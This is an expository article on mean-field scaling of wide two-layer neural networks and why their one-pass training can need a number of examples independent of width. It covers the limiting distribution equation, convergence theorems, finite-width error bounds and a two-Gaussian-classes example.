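# Mean-field scaling of wide neural networks and why sample complexity can be independent of the number of neurons

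## Two-layer networks, width and sample complexity

Mean-field scaling sets up a wide neural network so that its output is the average of what its hidden neurons compute, and scales the learning rate to match. The name comes from physics, where a mean-field theory replaces the many separate forces on a particle with one average force. In *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018) showed that under this scaling, the training of a very wide network closely follows an equation that does not include the number of neurons. In *One lecture on two-layer neural networks*, Montanari (2018) credits three other groups with finding related results independently at about the same time. If the equation reaches a good solution in a fixed time, a network with ten times as many neurons needs no more training examples, although the usual method of counting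 parameters would suggest that it does.

### The network and how it learns

A two-layer network takes an input x, which is a list of d numbers, and returns a single number. In between sits one hidden layer of N neurons, and N is the width of the network. (The "two" counts layers of weights.) Neuron i carries d input weights wᵢ, an offset bᵢ and an output weight aᵢ, and it contributes

aᵢ σ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ).

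Here wᵢ·x multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the products. The activation function σ is a fixed nonlinear function of one variable, for instance the ReLU, which returns max(0, z), or an S-shaped sigmoid. All the numbers belonging to one neuron form a vector θᵢ with D entries, so D = d + 2 in this case. The output of the network is the sum of the contributions times a constant c, the prefactor:

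f(x) = c · Σᵢ aᵢ σ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ).

The data are pairs (x, y) drawn independently from one unknown distribution. The label y is a target function of x, possibly with added noise. The squared loss of the network f on one example is (y − f(x))². The average loss over the training examples is the training error, and the expected loss on a new example is the population risk, which is the quantity we want to be small. When there are more weights than examples, many settings of the weights usually give zero training error. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2023) points out that these settings can have very different errors on new data.

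Stochastic gradient descent starts from random weights. At each step it takes one example, computes the gradient of the loss on that example (how the loss would change with each weight), and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that loss. The learning rate η sets the size of the adjustment. Mei and colleagues assume one-pass training, in which no example is used twice. This makes the theory much simpler, because each step then follows, on average, the gradient of the population risk, and the number of steps equals the number of examples. Montanari describes the hope as reaching good weights before the data run out. The sample complexity n is the number of examples needed to reach a given population risk.

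### Why more neurons might seem to need more examples

In one simulation, Mei and colleagues used d = 40 inputs and N = 800 neurons. They left out the offsets and output weights, so the network had 32,000 weights. Including both would give it 33,600 parameters, and doubling the width would then bring the total to 67,200.

Older theory ties the amount of data needed to this count. Bartlett (1998), in *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks*, sums up earlier results as suggesting that the number of examples should grow at least linearly with the number of adjustable parameters. The argument uses the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of networks can label yes or no in every possible combination. If a class can produce every labelling of a set of points, fitting one of them is no evidence that the network will label new points correctly, so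 a guarantee needs more examples than the VC dimension. For ReLU and other piecewise linear activations, *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) bounds the VC dimension between constant multiples of WL log(W/L) and WL log W, where W is the number of weights and L the number of layers. With two layers, that is roughly W log W. Doubling the neurons therefore slightly more than doubles the data the guarantee requires, even though the target is unchanged.

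The arithmetic is right, but it gives a worst-case bound. The bound covers every function the network could represent and every distribution of inputs, whereas a training run starts from particular random weights and has one target. Zhao (2026) notes more generally in *From Approximation to Emergence* that such a bound can be valid but numerically loose for networks that fit their training data exactly.

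Researchers disagree about how surprising this should be. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) objects to how often theory papers open with amazement that networks with more parameters than data points generalize. The complaint seems fair, since statisticians who work on non-parametric models have studied the limit of arbitrarily many parameters for decades. But it leaves open the narrower question of what replaces the number of weights in determining sample complexity, and for which training methods.

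### Dividing by N or by √N

The answer depends heavily on the prefactor. Kernel scaling sets c = 1/√N and mean-field scaling sets c = 1/N.

With 1/N the output is an average over neurons, so it depends only on the neuron distribution ρ, meaning how the vectors θᵢ are spread over their possible values. Copying every neuron in the 800-neuron network once, giving 1,600, leaves the function unchanged under mean-field scaling but multiplies it by √2 under kernel scaling. The advantage of 1/√N appears at the start of training, when the output weights have random signs and the contributions mostly cancel, leaving a sum of size about √N. Dividing by √N then gives an output of order one, meaning its size does not depend on N, whereas dividing by N gives an output near zero.

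The larger difference is in how far a neuron moves. Let gᵢ be the gradient of neuron i's contribution with respect to its own weights θᵢ. The size of gᵢ has nothing to do with N. One step of gradient descent on the squared loss changes the neuron by

Δθᵢ = 2ηc (y − f(x)) gᵢ.

To first order, the output at the same input then changes by

Δf(x) = c · Σᵢ gᵢ·Δθᵢ = 2ηc²N (y − f(x)) G,

where G is the average of |gᵢ|² over the neurons. The neuron's movement contains ηc and the output's contains ηc²N. Putting in the two prefactors, and writing ε for a small number that does not depend on N, gives the following sizes.

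| Prefactor c | Learning rate η | One neuron moves by about | The output changes by about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√N | ε | ε/√N | ε |
| 1/N | ε | ε/N | ε/N |
| 1/N | εN | ε | ε |
| 1/√N | ε√N | ε | ε√N |

The second row shows that dividing the output by N alone makes learning too slow. At N = 800, each step moves the output by 1/800 of the intended amount, and wider networks learn even more slowly. Multiplying the learning rate by N corrects this, and the update becomes Δθᵢ = 2ε(y − f(x))gᵢ, which depends on N only through f. The last row shows that changing the learning rate alone cannot turn kernel scaling into mean-field scaling. A learning rate large enough to move the neurons by ε would change the output by ε√N, which overshoots badly in a wide network.

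Under mean-field scaling, the network's output is an average over neurons, so it moves by ε only if the neurons typically move by about ε. Under kernel scaling, the neurons hardly have to move, because many tiny shifts in a helpful direction add up. Each shift is about 0.035ε at N = 800 and a tenth of that at N = 80,000. The weights then stay so close to their initial values that training resembles regression with fixed features. Under mean-field scaling, the weight vectors can turn towards the inputs that matter, which is called feature learning.

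The same orders of magnitude appear in deeper networks, where, according to *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* (2024), hidden activations move by order 1/√N under kernel scaling and order one under mean-field scaling. Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, studies a three-layer linear network and requires that the output change at a rate independent of width and that every layer contribute. The only remaining choice is how far the hidden representations move. Kernel scaling is at the low end of that range. The high end, known as μP, agrees with mean-field scaling when there is only one hidden layer. Most software does not use mean-field scaling by default. According to *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026), the usual parameterization, which is also PyTorch's default, has no explicit prefactor,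 and the kernel description extends to it in the limit of infinite width.

Papers differ in where they put the factor N. Bach and Chizat (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks*, write it into the step size and explain that the limit needs it. Mei and colleagues have already absorbed it, so their update contains neither N nor the 1/N it cancels. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos (2018), in *Mean Field Analysis of Neural Networks*, leave it out. Their neurons move by order 1/N per step, so one unit of training time takes N steps, each with a fresh example. The limiting behaviour is of the same kind, but the number of examples needed grows with the width.

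So the sample count depends on whether the step size ε can stay fixed while N grows. Training time t is the number of steps times ε, so reaching time t takes t/ε examples. Mei and colleagues need ε to be small compared with 1/D, but not compared with 1/N. The 1/D condition arises because |gᵢ|² in the calculation above contains |x|², which grows with the number of inputs, and ε has to offset this growth. If a time of order one is enough to learn the target, the number of examples is of order D, whatever the width.

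The 800-neuron simulation used a step size of one millionth, so each unit of training time took a million examples, about thirty times the number of weights. The claim is that a network with N = 8,000 would also need a million examples per unit of training time. This does not guarantee that a network can learn from fewer examples than it has weights.

### The targets

Much of the theory concerns targets that are far simpler than the networks learning them. A single-index target, such as y = (x₁ + x₂)², depends on the input through only one direction. Misiakiewicz and Montanari call such targets ridge functions and note that, with d inputs, each has only d free parameters, plus a few for the shape of the curve. With 40 inputs, that is about 40 unknowns, compared with the network's 33,600 weights.

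A multi-index target depends on only a few directions in the input. For example, y = x₁ · max(0, x₂) depends on two. A sparse parity is a special case in which every input coordinate is +1 or −1 and the label is the product of a few of them, such as y = x₃x₁₁x₂₇. There are 9,880 ways to choose three coordinates out of 40, so fourteen well-chosen yes-or-no answers are enough to identify the right three, but finding them by gradient descent is harder.

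### What "independent of the number of neurons" can mean

People use the phrase for three different claims, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

The claim closest to the calculation above is that width barely changes the training path once a network is wide enough. If a network with 800 neurons and one with 8,000 draw their starting weights from the same distribution and train under mean-field scaling, with the same step size and the same stream of examples, their population risks should stay close up to any fixed training time, and closer still if both networks are wider. Misiakiewicz (2021), in *Mean-Field Theory of Two-Layers Neural Networks*, explains that the behaviour depends on ρ, so it is insensitive to N once there are enough neurons to approximate ρ. The shared path can still be a bad one. Montanari shows a simulation in which gradient descent fails unless it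 starts close to an optimum, and extra neurons that follow the same path would fail too. According to *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, when and how fast a mean-field network of finite width reaches the best solution is still an open problem under realistic assumptions. Kernel scaling also has a fixed limit as N grows, so the reason to prefer one scaling over the other has to come from how many examples each limit needs, since both have stable paths.

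Bartlett had shown earlier, in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, that when a network has small weights and small squared error on the training examples, its performance on new data depends on the size of the weights rather than their number. The same bound therefore applies to every width and every training method. The prefactor matters here too. If every output weight has size A, the total output weight, including the prefactor, is A at any width under mean-field scaling but A√N under kernel scaling. Such a bound limits the gap between training error and population risk, but it leaves open whether training ever finds small weights with a small training error. Mei and colleagues present their result as the gradient-descent analogue of Bartlett's result for methods that minimize the training error.

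The third claim concerns which targets are learnable at all. *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (Vaintrob and Hänni, 2026) studies networks that learn by Bayesian conditioning instead of gradient descent, starting with a probability distribution over weights and shifting it towards weights that fit the data. A family of targets counts as learnable if the number of examples it needs grows no faster than some power of d. The paper proves that the same targets are learnable at infinite width as at widths polynomial in d. It does not claim that practical training algorithms find these solutions. The standard is also loose, since a target that takes d² examples at one width and d⁵ at another is learnable at both. Even if doubling the number of neurons always doubled the number of examples needed, the target would still count as learnable at any width polynomial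 in d.

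## How training becomes an equation for the distribution of neurons

The claim that wide networks follow a common training path comes from a short calculation with the population risk. Write φ(x; θ) for the contribution of a neuron with weights θ, so that the output f(x) is the average of φ(x; θᵢ) over the N neurons. Mei and colleagues start by multiplying out the square in R = E[(y − f(x))²], where E means the average over the data distribution:

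R = E[y²] + (2/N) Σᵢ V(θᵢ) + (1/N²) Σᵢⱼ U(θᵢ, θⱼ),

V(θ) = −E[y φ(x; θ)],

U(θ, θ′) = E[φ(x; θ) φ(x; θ′)].

The first term is the risk of a network that always outputs zero. The potential V is low when a neuron's output tends to have the same sign as the target y. The interaction U is positive when two neurons' outputs tend to agree and negative when they tend to cancel. In the physics picture, V is an outside force on each particle and U is a force between pairs.

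Both sums are averages, one over neurons and one over pairs of neurons, so the risk depends only on the neuron distribution ρ:

R(ρ) = E[y²] + 2 ∫ V(θ) ρ(dθ) + ∫∫ U(θ, θ′) ρ(dθ) ρ(dθ′).

This formula contains no N, and it applies to smooth distributions as well as finite sets of neurons. Restricting the network to a finite number of neurons also raises the lowest achievable risk only slightly. If we draw N neurons at random from the best distribution, pairs of different neurons reproduce the double integral on average, and only the N of the N² terms that pair a neuron with itself differ. Mei and colleagues conclude that the lowest risk at width N is within K/N of the lowest risk at any width, where K bounds the average of U(θ, θ) under the best distribution.

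As a simple example, let each neuron be linear, with contribution w·x, let the inputs be independent with mean zero and variance one, and let the label be y = x₁. Then V(w) = −w₁ and U(w, w′) = w·w′. The risk is |m − e₁|², where m is the average weight vector and e₁ = (1, 0, …, 0). This network can compute only linear functions, but every step of the argument can be done by hand.

### The limiting equation

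With the learning rate from mean-field scaling, one step of gradient descent, averaged over the choice of example, moves neuron i by

Δθᵢ = −2ε ∇Ψ(θᵢ; ρ), where Ψ(θ; ρ) = V(θ) + ∫ U(θ, θ′) ρ(dθ′).

Substituting the definitions of V and U gives Ψ(θ; ρ) = E[(f(x) − y) φ(x; θ)], the correlation between a neuron's contribution and the network's current error. Each neuron moves downhill on Ψ, towards weights that would cancel the error. The other neurons affect it only through f, where each has a share of 1/N. In the toy case, −∇Ψ = e₁ − m, so every neuron moves in the same direction, and they all stop when the average m reaches e₁.

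As ε shrinks, the steps merge into continuous motion with velocity −2∇Ψ(θ; ρₜ). Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden (2018), in *Trainability and Accuracy of Neural Networks*, give a short derivation of what this does to the distribution. Take any smooth function χ of the weights. By the chain rule, its average over the neurons changes at the rate

d/dt ∫ χ dρₜ = −2 ∫ ∇χ · ∇Ψ(θ; ρₜ) dρₜ.

Integration by parts takes the derivative off χ. Since χ was arbitrary, the distribution must satisfy

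∂ρₜ/∂t = 2 ∇·(ρₜ ∇Ψ(θ; ρₜ)).

This partial differential equation is the mean-field limit. It has the same form as a conservation law for a fluid, because the density of neurons at a point changes only when neurons flow in or out. The velocity depends on ρₜ itself, so the equation is nonlinear and usually hard to solve.

Nothing in the derivation required N to be large. If training used exact gradients and continuous time, a network of 800 neurons would already solve the equation. As Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden note, the infinite network solves the same equation from a different starting point, namely the full distribution ρ₀ instead of N random draws from it. In the toy case the average weight vector obeys dm/dt = 2(e₁ − m) at every width, so

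mₜ = e₁ + e^(−2t) (m₀ − e₁),

and the risk falls as e^(−4t). Networks of 800 and 80,000 neurons differ only in m₀. Real training adds two further differences from the equation, because its steps have a finite size and each one uses a single random example.

The groups that derived this equation in 2018 obtained different results about it. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden used formal asymptotic arguments and said that rigorous proofs should be possible. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos rigorously proved convergence for stochastic gradient descent when the number of steps grows with the width. Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, proved convergence for exact gradients and allowed smooth losses other than the squared loss. Mei and colleagues gave explicit error bounds at finite N and ε, which are needed for a statement about sample complexity.

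### Steepest descent by moving neurons

Ordinary gradient descent with a small step τ goes approximately to the point that minimizes the function plus the squared distance travelled, divided by 2τ. The limiting equation does the same with distributions in place of points:

ρₜ₊τ ≈ the ρ that minimizes R(ρ) + W₂(ρ, ρₜ)² / (2τ).

Here W₂ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far neurons have to travel to turn one distribution into another. For two sets of N neurons, pair each neuron in the first set with one in the second so that the mean squared distance within pairs is as small as possible. The square root of that minimum is W₂. For general distributions the definition is

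W₂(ρ, ρ′)² = inf ∫ |θ − θ′|² γ(dθ, dθ′),

where the infimum runs over all joint distributions γ whose two marginals are ρ and ρ′.

Training in the limit is therefore a gradient flow in Wasserstein distance: it lowers the risk as fast as possible for a given amount of neuron movement. The risk can never rise along the path, because

dR/dt = −4 ∫ |∇Ψ(θ; ρₜ)|² ρₜ(dθ).

It stops falling when ∇Ψ is zero wherever there are neurons, and this can happen well before the risk reaches its minimum.

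### Convex risk, local moves

R(ρ) is convex in ρ, because mixing two populations of neurons mixes their outputs in the same proportions, and the squared loss is convex in the output. If a distribution ρ′ has lower risk than ρ, then a mixture of 99% ρ and 1% ρ′ has a risk of at most 0.99 R(ρ) + 0.01 R(ρ′), which is lower than R(ρ). So unless ρ is already optimal, some small change to it lowers the risk, which seems to rule out getting stuck.

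Gradient descent cannot make that change. In a network with 800 neurons, eight neurons would have to jump to a distant part of weight space, whereas training moves all 800 a little at a time. Mei and colleagues call this restriction local conservation of mass. If the neurons form two separate clumps, the share in each stays fixed as long as the clumps stay apart.

In the extreme case where all neurons start with identical weights, they receive identical updates and stay identical, so a network of any width computes only what a single neuron can. Slightly different starting weights may not help either. Suppose ∇Ψ is zero at the shared position and Ψ curves upwards in every direction. Mei and colleagues prove that any distribution that starts close enough to this point collapses onto it exponentially fast, even if another distribution has a much lower risk.

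Training can get stuck at a stationary point, where Ψ is flat at every neuron's position, without reaching a global minimum, where every neuron sits at the lowest value Ψ takes anywhere. The condition for a global minimum depends on Ψ at positions with no neurons, and the motion of the existing neurons gives no direct information about Ψ there.

Mei and colleagues constructed an example in which the final risk depends on the scale of the initial weights. A network with N = 800 neurons and input dimension d = 320 had to distinguish two Gaussian distributions with the same mean but different spreads. Its activation function was constant for negative inputs, dipped, and then rose steeply. Two runs differed only in the initial scale, 0.1 versus 0.4. One ended with a low risk and the other with a high risk, and the limiting equation tracked both.

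### When the limit reaches a global optimum

Chizat and Bach found conditions that rule out such failures, and the main ones concern how a neuron scales and where the neurons start.

The scaling condition is homogeneity. For a ReLU neuron a · max(0, w·x + b), multiplying a, w and b by λ > 0 multiplies the neuron's contribution by λ². For a sigmoid neuron, multiplying only the output weight a by λ multiplies the contribution by λ. Chizat and Bach treat both types. Any penalty on the weights in the loss must scale in the same way.

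The initial neurons must form a barrier in weight space. In the first type, the initial distribution must lie within a ball, and every continuous path from some small sphere around the origin to some larger one must cross the distribution. A uniform distribution on a sphere between the two satisfies this. In the second type, the barrier must separate large negative output weights from large positive ones. Setting every output weight to zero and spreading the remaining weights over their whole space satisfies this. When the weight space has more than one dimension, no finite number of neurons can form a barrier, so the condition makes sense only in the limit of infinitely many neurons.

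The theorem also assumes a smooth convex loss and some technical regularity, which excludes pathological functions that Chizat and Bach consider unimportant in practice. For sigmoid neurons, it needs a further condition on behaviour at very large weights. Finally, it assumes that the distribution ρₜ converges as t grows. Under these conditions, the limit is a global minimizer. A finite network whose starting weights approximate the barrier gets arbitrarily close to the minimum risk when N and t are both large enough, regardless of which grows faster.

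Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden give an argument that shows why homogeneity and the barrier matter. For a neuron with output weight a, the function Ψ has the form a·ψ(w), where ψ(w) is the correlation between the error and the neuron's activation (w here includes the offset). The equations of motion are then

da/dt = −2ψ(w), dw/dt = −2a ∇ψ(w).

Suppose training settles at a distribution that is not optimal. Then ψ must be nonzero somewhere, for instance positive with a peak at w₁, in a region that the neurons have all left. Because the initial neurons covered every w, some remained close to w₁ at every finite time. While ψ is positive, their output weights keep falling, and once an output weight is negative, the second equation moves w uphill towards the peak. These neurons gather at w₁ with increasingly negative output weights, which contradicts the assumption that all neurons have left the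 region. Even a tiny share of neurons near w₁ is enough for this argument, because their output weights can keep growing in magnitude.

The theorem gives no rate of convergence and no bound on N. It also does not quite apply to ordinary ReLU networks. Chizat and Bach cannot define the flow for these networks because the derivative of a ReLU neuron is discontinuous, so they prove their result for a modified network in which the weights enter through their signed squares and each neuron has a fixed sign.

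Their experiments used the ordinary version and suggest that modest widths can be enough. In one, a ReLU network with 4 neurons generated the labels, and training found a minimizer with 10 or 100 neurons but not with 5. On several synthetic problems, gradient descent needed only slightly more neurons than the simplest solution contained. Spacing neurons on a fixed grid and training only the output weights requires a number of neurons that grows exponentially with the dimension. These were small problems, though, and the failure with 5 neurons shows that a result proved for the limit may not hold for a particular finite network.

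### How closely a finite network follows the equation

A useful result about finite networks must bound the gap between real training and the limiting equation. Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2019) do this with a coupling argument that pairs each real neuron with an imaginary twin. The twin starts with the same weights but moves in the field of the exact distribution ρₜ, unaffected by the other neurons. The twins are therefore independent of one another, and each twin's weights have distribution ρₜ at time t.

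The argument goes from the equation to real training in four stages. The bounds below are for fixed output weights and leave out constants and logarithms.

1. N independent twins have nearly the risk R(ρₜ). Changing one neuron alters the risk by at most order 1/N, so the random error is about 1/√N.
2. Letting the neurons interact with one another, instead of with ρₜ, adds an error of about e^(KT)/√N.
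3. Replacing continuous motion by steps of size ε adds about e^(KT) ε.
4. Using one random example per step, instead of the exact gradient, adds about e^(KT) √(TDε).

The exponential arises in the same way each time, and the second stage shows it most simply. Let Δ(t) be the largest distance between a neuron and its twin up to time t. They drift apart for two reasons. Once they are at different positions, different forces act on them, and if the forces vary smoothly this contributes at most KΔ(t). In addition, the average force from N random neurons differs from the force of the exact distribution by some δ, of order 1/√N up to logarithms. Together,

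dΔ/dt ≤ KΔ + δ, with Δ(0) = 0.

Grönwall's inequality turns this into Δ(T) ≤ (δ/K)(e^(KT) − 1). This bound grows exponentially with T, but it is proportional to δ, which shrinks as N grows. When N is large, each neuron therefore stays close to its twin, and the neurons remain nearly independent even though they interact. Probabilists call this propagation of chaos, where "chaos" means independence.

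The resulting theorem rests on four assumptions, which Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari label A1 to A4:

- A1: the step size follows a bounded schedule without sudden jumps. A constant step size satisfies this.
- A2: the labels and the activation function are bounded, and the gradient of the activation with respect to the weights rarely takes extreme values (its tails are no heavier than Gaussian ones).
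- A3: V and U, with the output weights factored out, have gradients that are bounded and change at a bounded rate as the weights change.
- A4: the initial output weights are bounded.

A2 excludes the ReLU but allows sigmoids and a ReLU with a ceiling. Now let T ≥ 1. If the output weights stay fixed during training, then with probability at least 1 − e^(−z²), the risk of the network differs from the risk in the limiting equation, at every step up to time T, by at most

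K e^(KT) (√(log N) + z)/√N + K e^(KT) (√(D + log N) + z) √ε.

If training also changes the output weights, e^(KT³) replaces e^(KT) in both terms, and ε must be below 1/[K₀ (D + log N + z²) e^(K₀T³)]. The exponent is cubic because output weights can grow in proportion to time. The force between two neurons contains the product of their output weights, so the rate at which errors grow can increase like T², which gives T³ in the exponent over a time T.

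The constants K and K₀ depend only on the bounds in the four assumptions. The dimension D appears in the term with the step size but no longer in the term with 1/√N. In the 2018 version of the theorem, D appeared in both terms, so the guarantee required N to be much larger than D. In the 2019 version, a fixed number of neurons can be enough in any dimension if the bounds in A2 and A3 do not grow with the dimension, which one has to check for each problem.

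To see what the theorem gives in numbers, suppose K = 1 and compare how its first term changes.

| Change | Output weights fixed | Output weights trained |
|---|---|---|
| N multiplied by 100 | about 10 times smaller | about 10 times smaller |
| T doubled from 1 to 2 | 2.7 times larger | 1,100 times larger |
| T doubled again, from 2 to 4 | 7.4 times larger | 2 × 10²⁴ times larger |

The first row ignores the logarithm. √(log N) rises by 30% between 800 and 80,000 neurons, so the real gain is closer to a factor of 8. Offsetting the first doubling of T takes about 7 times as many neurons if the output weights are fixed, and 1.2 million times as many if they are trained. After the second doubling, the bound for trained output weights is useless for any network that could fit on a computer.

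Adding neurons does not reduce the second term. Making it ten times smaller requires a step size a hundred times smaller, and so a hundred times as many examples to reach the same T. The term also contains log N, so the guaranteed number of examples depends slightly on width. With D = 40, going from 800 to 80,000 neurons raises D + log N by about 10%. The dependence on T is a much bigger problem, because when the output weights are trained, the condition on ε makes the guaranteed number of examples grow at least as fast as e^(K₀T³).

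Mei and colleagues do not expect anyone to remove the exponential growth without further assumptions, because the general setting includes unstable training. When a slight difference in starting weights determines which of two solutions a network reaches, early random errors grow exponentially. In the toy case, by contrast, the average weights of a finite network and of the infinite one obey the same equation, so under exact gradients their difference shrinks as e^(−2t). The bound covers the worst case across both kinds of problem, and later work on specific targets obtains much stronger results by exploiting their structure.

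One cannot simply combine this theorem with Chizat and Bach's to find a sufficient width, because theirs guarantees a good solution eventually but gives no value for T, which appears in the exponent.

### The randomness that remains

An upper bound does not determine how far a typical finite network is from the limit. The central limit theorem suggests a deviation of order 1/√N, since the output is an average over nearly independent neurons. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos proved a result of this kind in 2018, and Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden derived one by formal arguments.

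Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden also found that the deviation shrinks from order 1/√N to order 1/N if the neurons keep covering the whole space of input weights and training lasts much longer than log N. As in the toy case, training corrects an unlucky initial draw. However, the calculation assumes exact gradients. With random batches of examples, the same accuracy requires a batch size that grows like N² at each step, so getting the extra accuracy from a wider network takes more data.

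The size of the 1/√N deviation remained implicit until 2026, when Descours, Guillin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Wide Two-Layer Neural Networks*, worked out its exact distribution. They show that √N times the deviation in the output at a given input tends to a Gaussian variable with mean zero and variance

Var[h₀(θ)] + α² ∫₀ᵗ Var[qₛ(x, y)] ds.

The first term comes from the random initial weights θ. The function h₀ measures how much a neuron that starts at θ affects the output at time t, and is found by solving a second differential equation backwards from time t. The second term adds up the noise from the training examples, where qₛ measures how much an example used at time s affects the final output. The proof assumes a very smooth, bounded activation function. The result can be used to estimate the uncertainty of a prediction without training many networks from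 different starting weights, as the paper demonstrates on a one-dimensional regression problem.

The two terms have the same order only because the step size in this set-up is α/N, which makes the number of examples grow with the width. If the step size is a fixed ε, adding neurons still averages out the randomness of the initialization, but not the noise in the data, because every neuron's update uses the same example. The deviation caused by this noise stays at order √ε however wide the network is, consistent with the second term of the 2019 bound. Two wide networks trained on the same stream of examples share this noise, so they can be closer to each other than either is to the solution of the limiting equation.

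*Fluctuations of Nonlinear Observables in Mean Field Neural Network Training* (Descours and Lacour, 2026) extends the result to quantities, such as the loss, that depend on the neuron distribution in a nonlinear but differentiable way. These also have Gaussian deviations of order 1/√N, with a variance determined by the derivative of the quantity at the limiting distribution. For the squared loss, this derivative is proportional to the remaining error f(x) − y. If the limiting network fits the target exactly, the deviation in the risk is therefore smaller than order 1/√N. Halfway through training, when the error is still large, networks of the same width can differ noticeably in risk because of their different random initial weights.

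## Two Gaussian classes learned in a single pass over the data

A bound on the gap between training and the limiting equation turns into a statement about data once we count the steps. Suppose the equation brings the risk close to its minimum by time t\*. With one example per step, a network that follows the equation then needs

k = t\*/ε

examples. Mei and colleagues point out that N affects neither t\* nor the condition that ε be small compared with 1/D. If t\* is of order one, k is therefore of order D at every width large enough for the equation to apply.

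### Where the 1/D comes from

Noise in the gradient limits ε. For a neuron that computes σ(w·x), with D = d weights, each update is a multiple of the input x. If the coordinates of x have size about one, x has length about √D, but the update averaged over all possible examples has length of order one. Nearly all of a single update is therefore noise that depends on the particular example.

Over k steps, the average parts move the neuron by about kε = t. The noise points in a new random direction at each step, so its squared lengths add up, giving k·ε²·D = tεD. After time t, the noise has displaced the neuron by about √(tεD), which is small only if ε is much smaller than 1/(tD).

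For example, with D = 100, t\* = 5 and ε = 0.01/D = 0.0001, the noise displaces each neuron by about √0.05 ≈ 0.22, up to a constant, and training takes 5/0.0001 = 50,000 examples. The table's third column shows this count at two widths.

| Width N | Weights | Examples if ε = 0.01/D | Examples if ε = 0.01/(D + log N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 53,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 50,000 | 56,900 |

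The narrower network has two weights per example and the wider one has 2,000. The saving is in data, not computation, since 50,000 steps involve 5 billion weight updates in the narrower network and 5 trillion in the wider one.

The last column is closer to what the theorem guarantees. The log N beside the step size in the bound of Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari is there because their proof controls the neuron with the most noise. Up to a constant, the noise in one neuron exceeds √(Tε)·(√D + u) with probability at most e^(−u²). To make it unlikely that any of the N neurons exceeds this level, u² has to be at least about log N, which is 6.9 for a thousand neurons and 13.8 for a million. Keeping the guarantee equally tight with a thousand times as many neurons then takes 6% more examples.

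This logarithm is probably a by-product of the proof. The risk depends on an average over neurons, and the average squared noise does not grow with N, even though its maximum over neurons does. The logarithm also makes little practical difference until log N is comparable with D, which at D = 40 would take about 10¹⁷ neurons.

The condition on ε itself matters more. Demir and Doğan (2026), in *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks*, studied one-pass training when ε is of order 1/D, so that the noise does not vanish. In one simulation they used d = N = 1,000, about 2,000 examples and a step size equivalent to ε = 0.8/D. The target depended on a single direction of the input, but training also moved the neurons along the other 999 directions, in a pattern shared across neurons. The largest eigenvalue of the matrix of overlaps between neurons in those directions reached 63, compared with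 about 4 for random initial weights. This shared movement adds variance to the output and so increases the error on new data. In further simulations, networks generalized better when the irrelevant part of each weight vector kept its initial direction, but arranging this requires already knowing which direction is relevant.

*Phase diagram of Stochastic Gradient Descent in high-dimensional two-layer neural networks* (2022) describes a trade-off between learning rate and width over a broad range of both. Anyone claiming that width does not matter therefore has to specify how the learning rate changes with width.

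### The two classes

Mei and colleagues apply the argument to a problem with two equally likely classes, both centred on the origin. In the wide class, y = +1 and each coordinate of x is an independent Gaussian variable with standard deviation 1 + Δ. In the narrow class, y = −1 and the standard deviation is 1 − Δ. A linear function of x cannot separate the classes, because they have the same mean, but the length of x separates them almost perfectly when d is large. At d = 40 and Δ = 0.8, a typical input has length 11.4 in the wide class and 1.3 in the narrow one. The problem is trivial once you know to measure the length, but the network has to learn this from examples.

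The neurons have no offsets or output weights. Their activation function σ is −2.5 for inputs below 0.5, 7.5 for inputs above 1.5, and linear in between.

Rotating all the inputs leaves the data distribution unchanged. If the initial distribution of weights has the same symmetry, the limiting equation preserves it, and only the distribution of the lengths r = |w| changes during training. A finite set of weight vectors in 40 dimensions cannot have this symmetry, so the simplification is available only in the limit. It reduces an equation in d dimensions to an equation in one:

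∂ρ̄ₜ/∂t = 2 ∂/∂r (ρ̄ₜ ∂ψ(r; ρ̄ₜ)/∂r).

Here ρ̄ₜ is the distribution of lengths at time t, and ψ is the function Ψ from the full equation, written in terms of r.

When d is very large, the risk has a simple formula. For a neuron of length r, the weighted input w·x is Gaussian with standard deviation (1 + Δ)r in the wide class and (1 − Δ)r in the narrow class. Let Q₊ and Q₋ be the average outputs of all the neurons in the two classes. With many neurons pointing in all directions, the network outputs nearly Q₊ on every input from the wide class and nearly Q₋ on every input from the narrow class, so

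R = ½(1 − Q₊)² + ½(1 + Q₋)².

Training has to find a set of lengths for which Q₊ is close to 1 and Q₋ is close to −1. Mei and colleagues found numerically that for Δ up to about 0.47, the best solution gives every neuron the same length. For larger Δ, a single length makes the two outputs differ too much, so the best solution uses a mixture of lengths.

### Simulation and theorem

The simulation with d = 40 and N = 800 used Δ = 0.8, a value at which the theory predicts such a mixture. The weight vectors started with lengths of about 0.8. Mei and colleagues recorded the 800 lengths after 1,000, 4 million and 10 million examples and compared the histograms with a numerical solution of the one-dimensional equation. The lengths did spread out, and the histograms closely matched the numerical solution, even though that solution was for infinite d and N.

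This is good evidence for the equation but little evidence about sample complexity. The step size of one millionth is 25,000 times smaller than 1/d, and the run used more than 300 examples per weight. All the paper's simulations also use N = 800, so none compares different widths, and the claim about the number of examples rests on the theorem.

For any accuracy η > 0 and failure probability δ > 0, the theorem guarantees that there are constants T and C₀ with the following property. If d is large enough, N is at least C₀d and ε = 1/(C₀d), then with probability at least 1 − δ the risk is within η of the lowest achievable risk at every step from C₀Td to 10C₀Td. The constants also depend on Δ and the initial distribution of lengths, but not on d or N. The number of examples is therefore linear in d and independent of N. Mei and colleagues do not give values for the constants, and their proof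 does not show how T grows as η shrinks, so the theorem cannot be used to predict how many examples a particular network needs.

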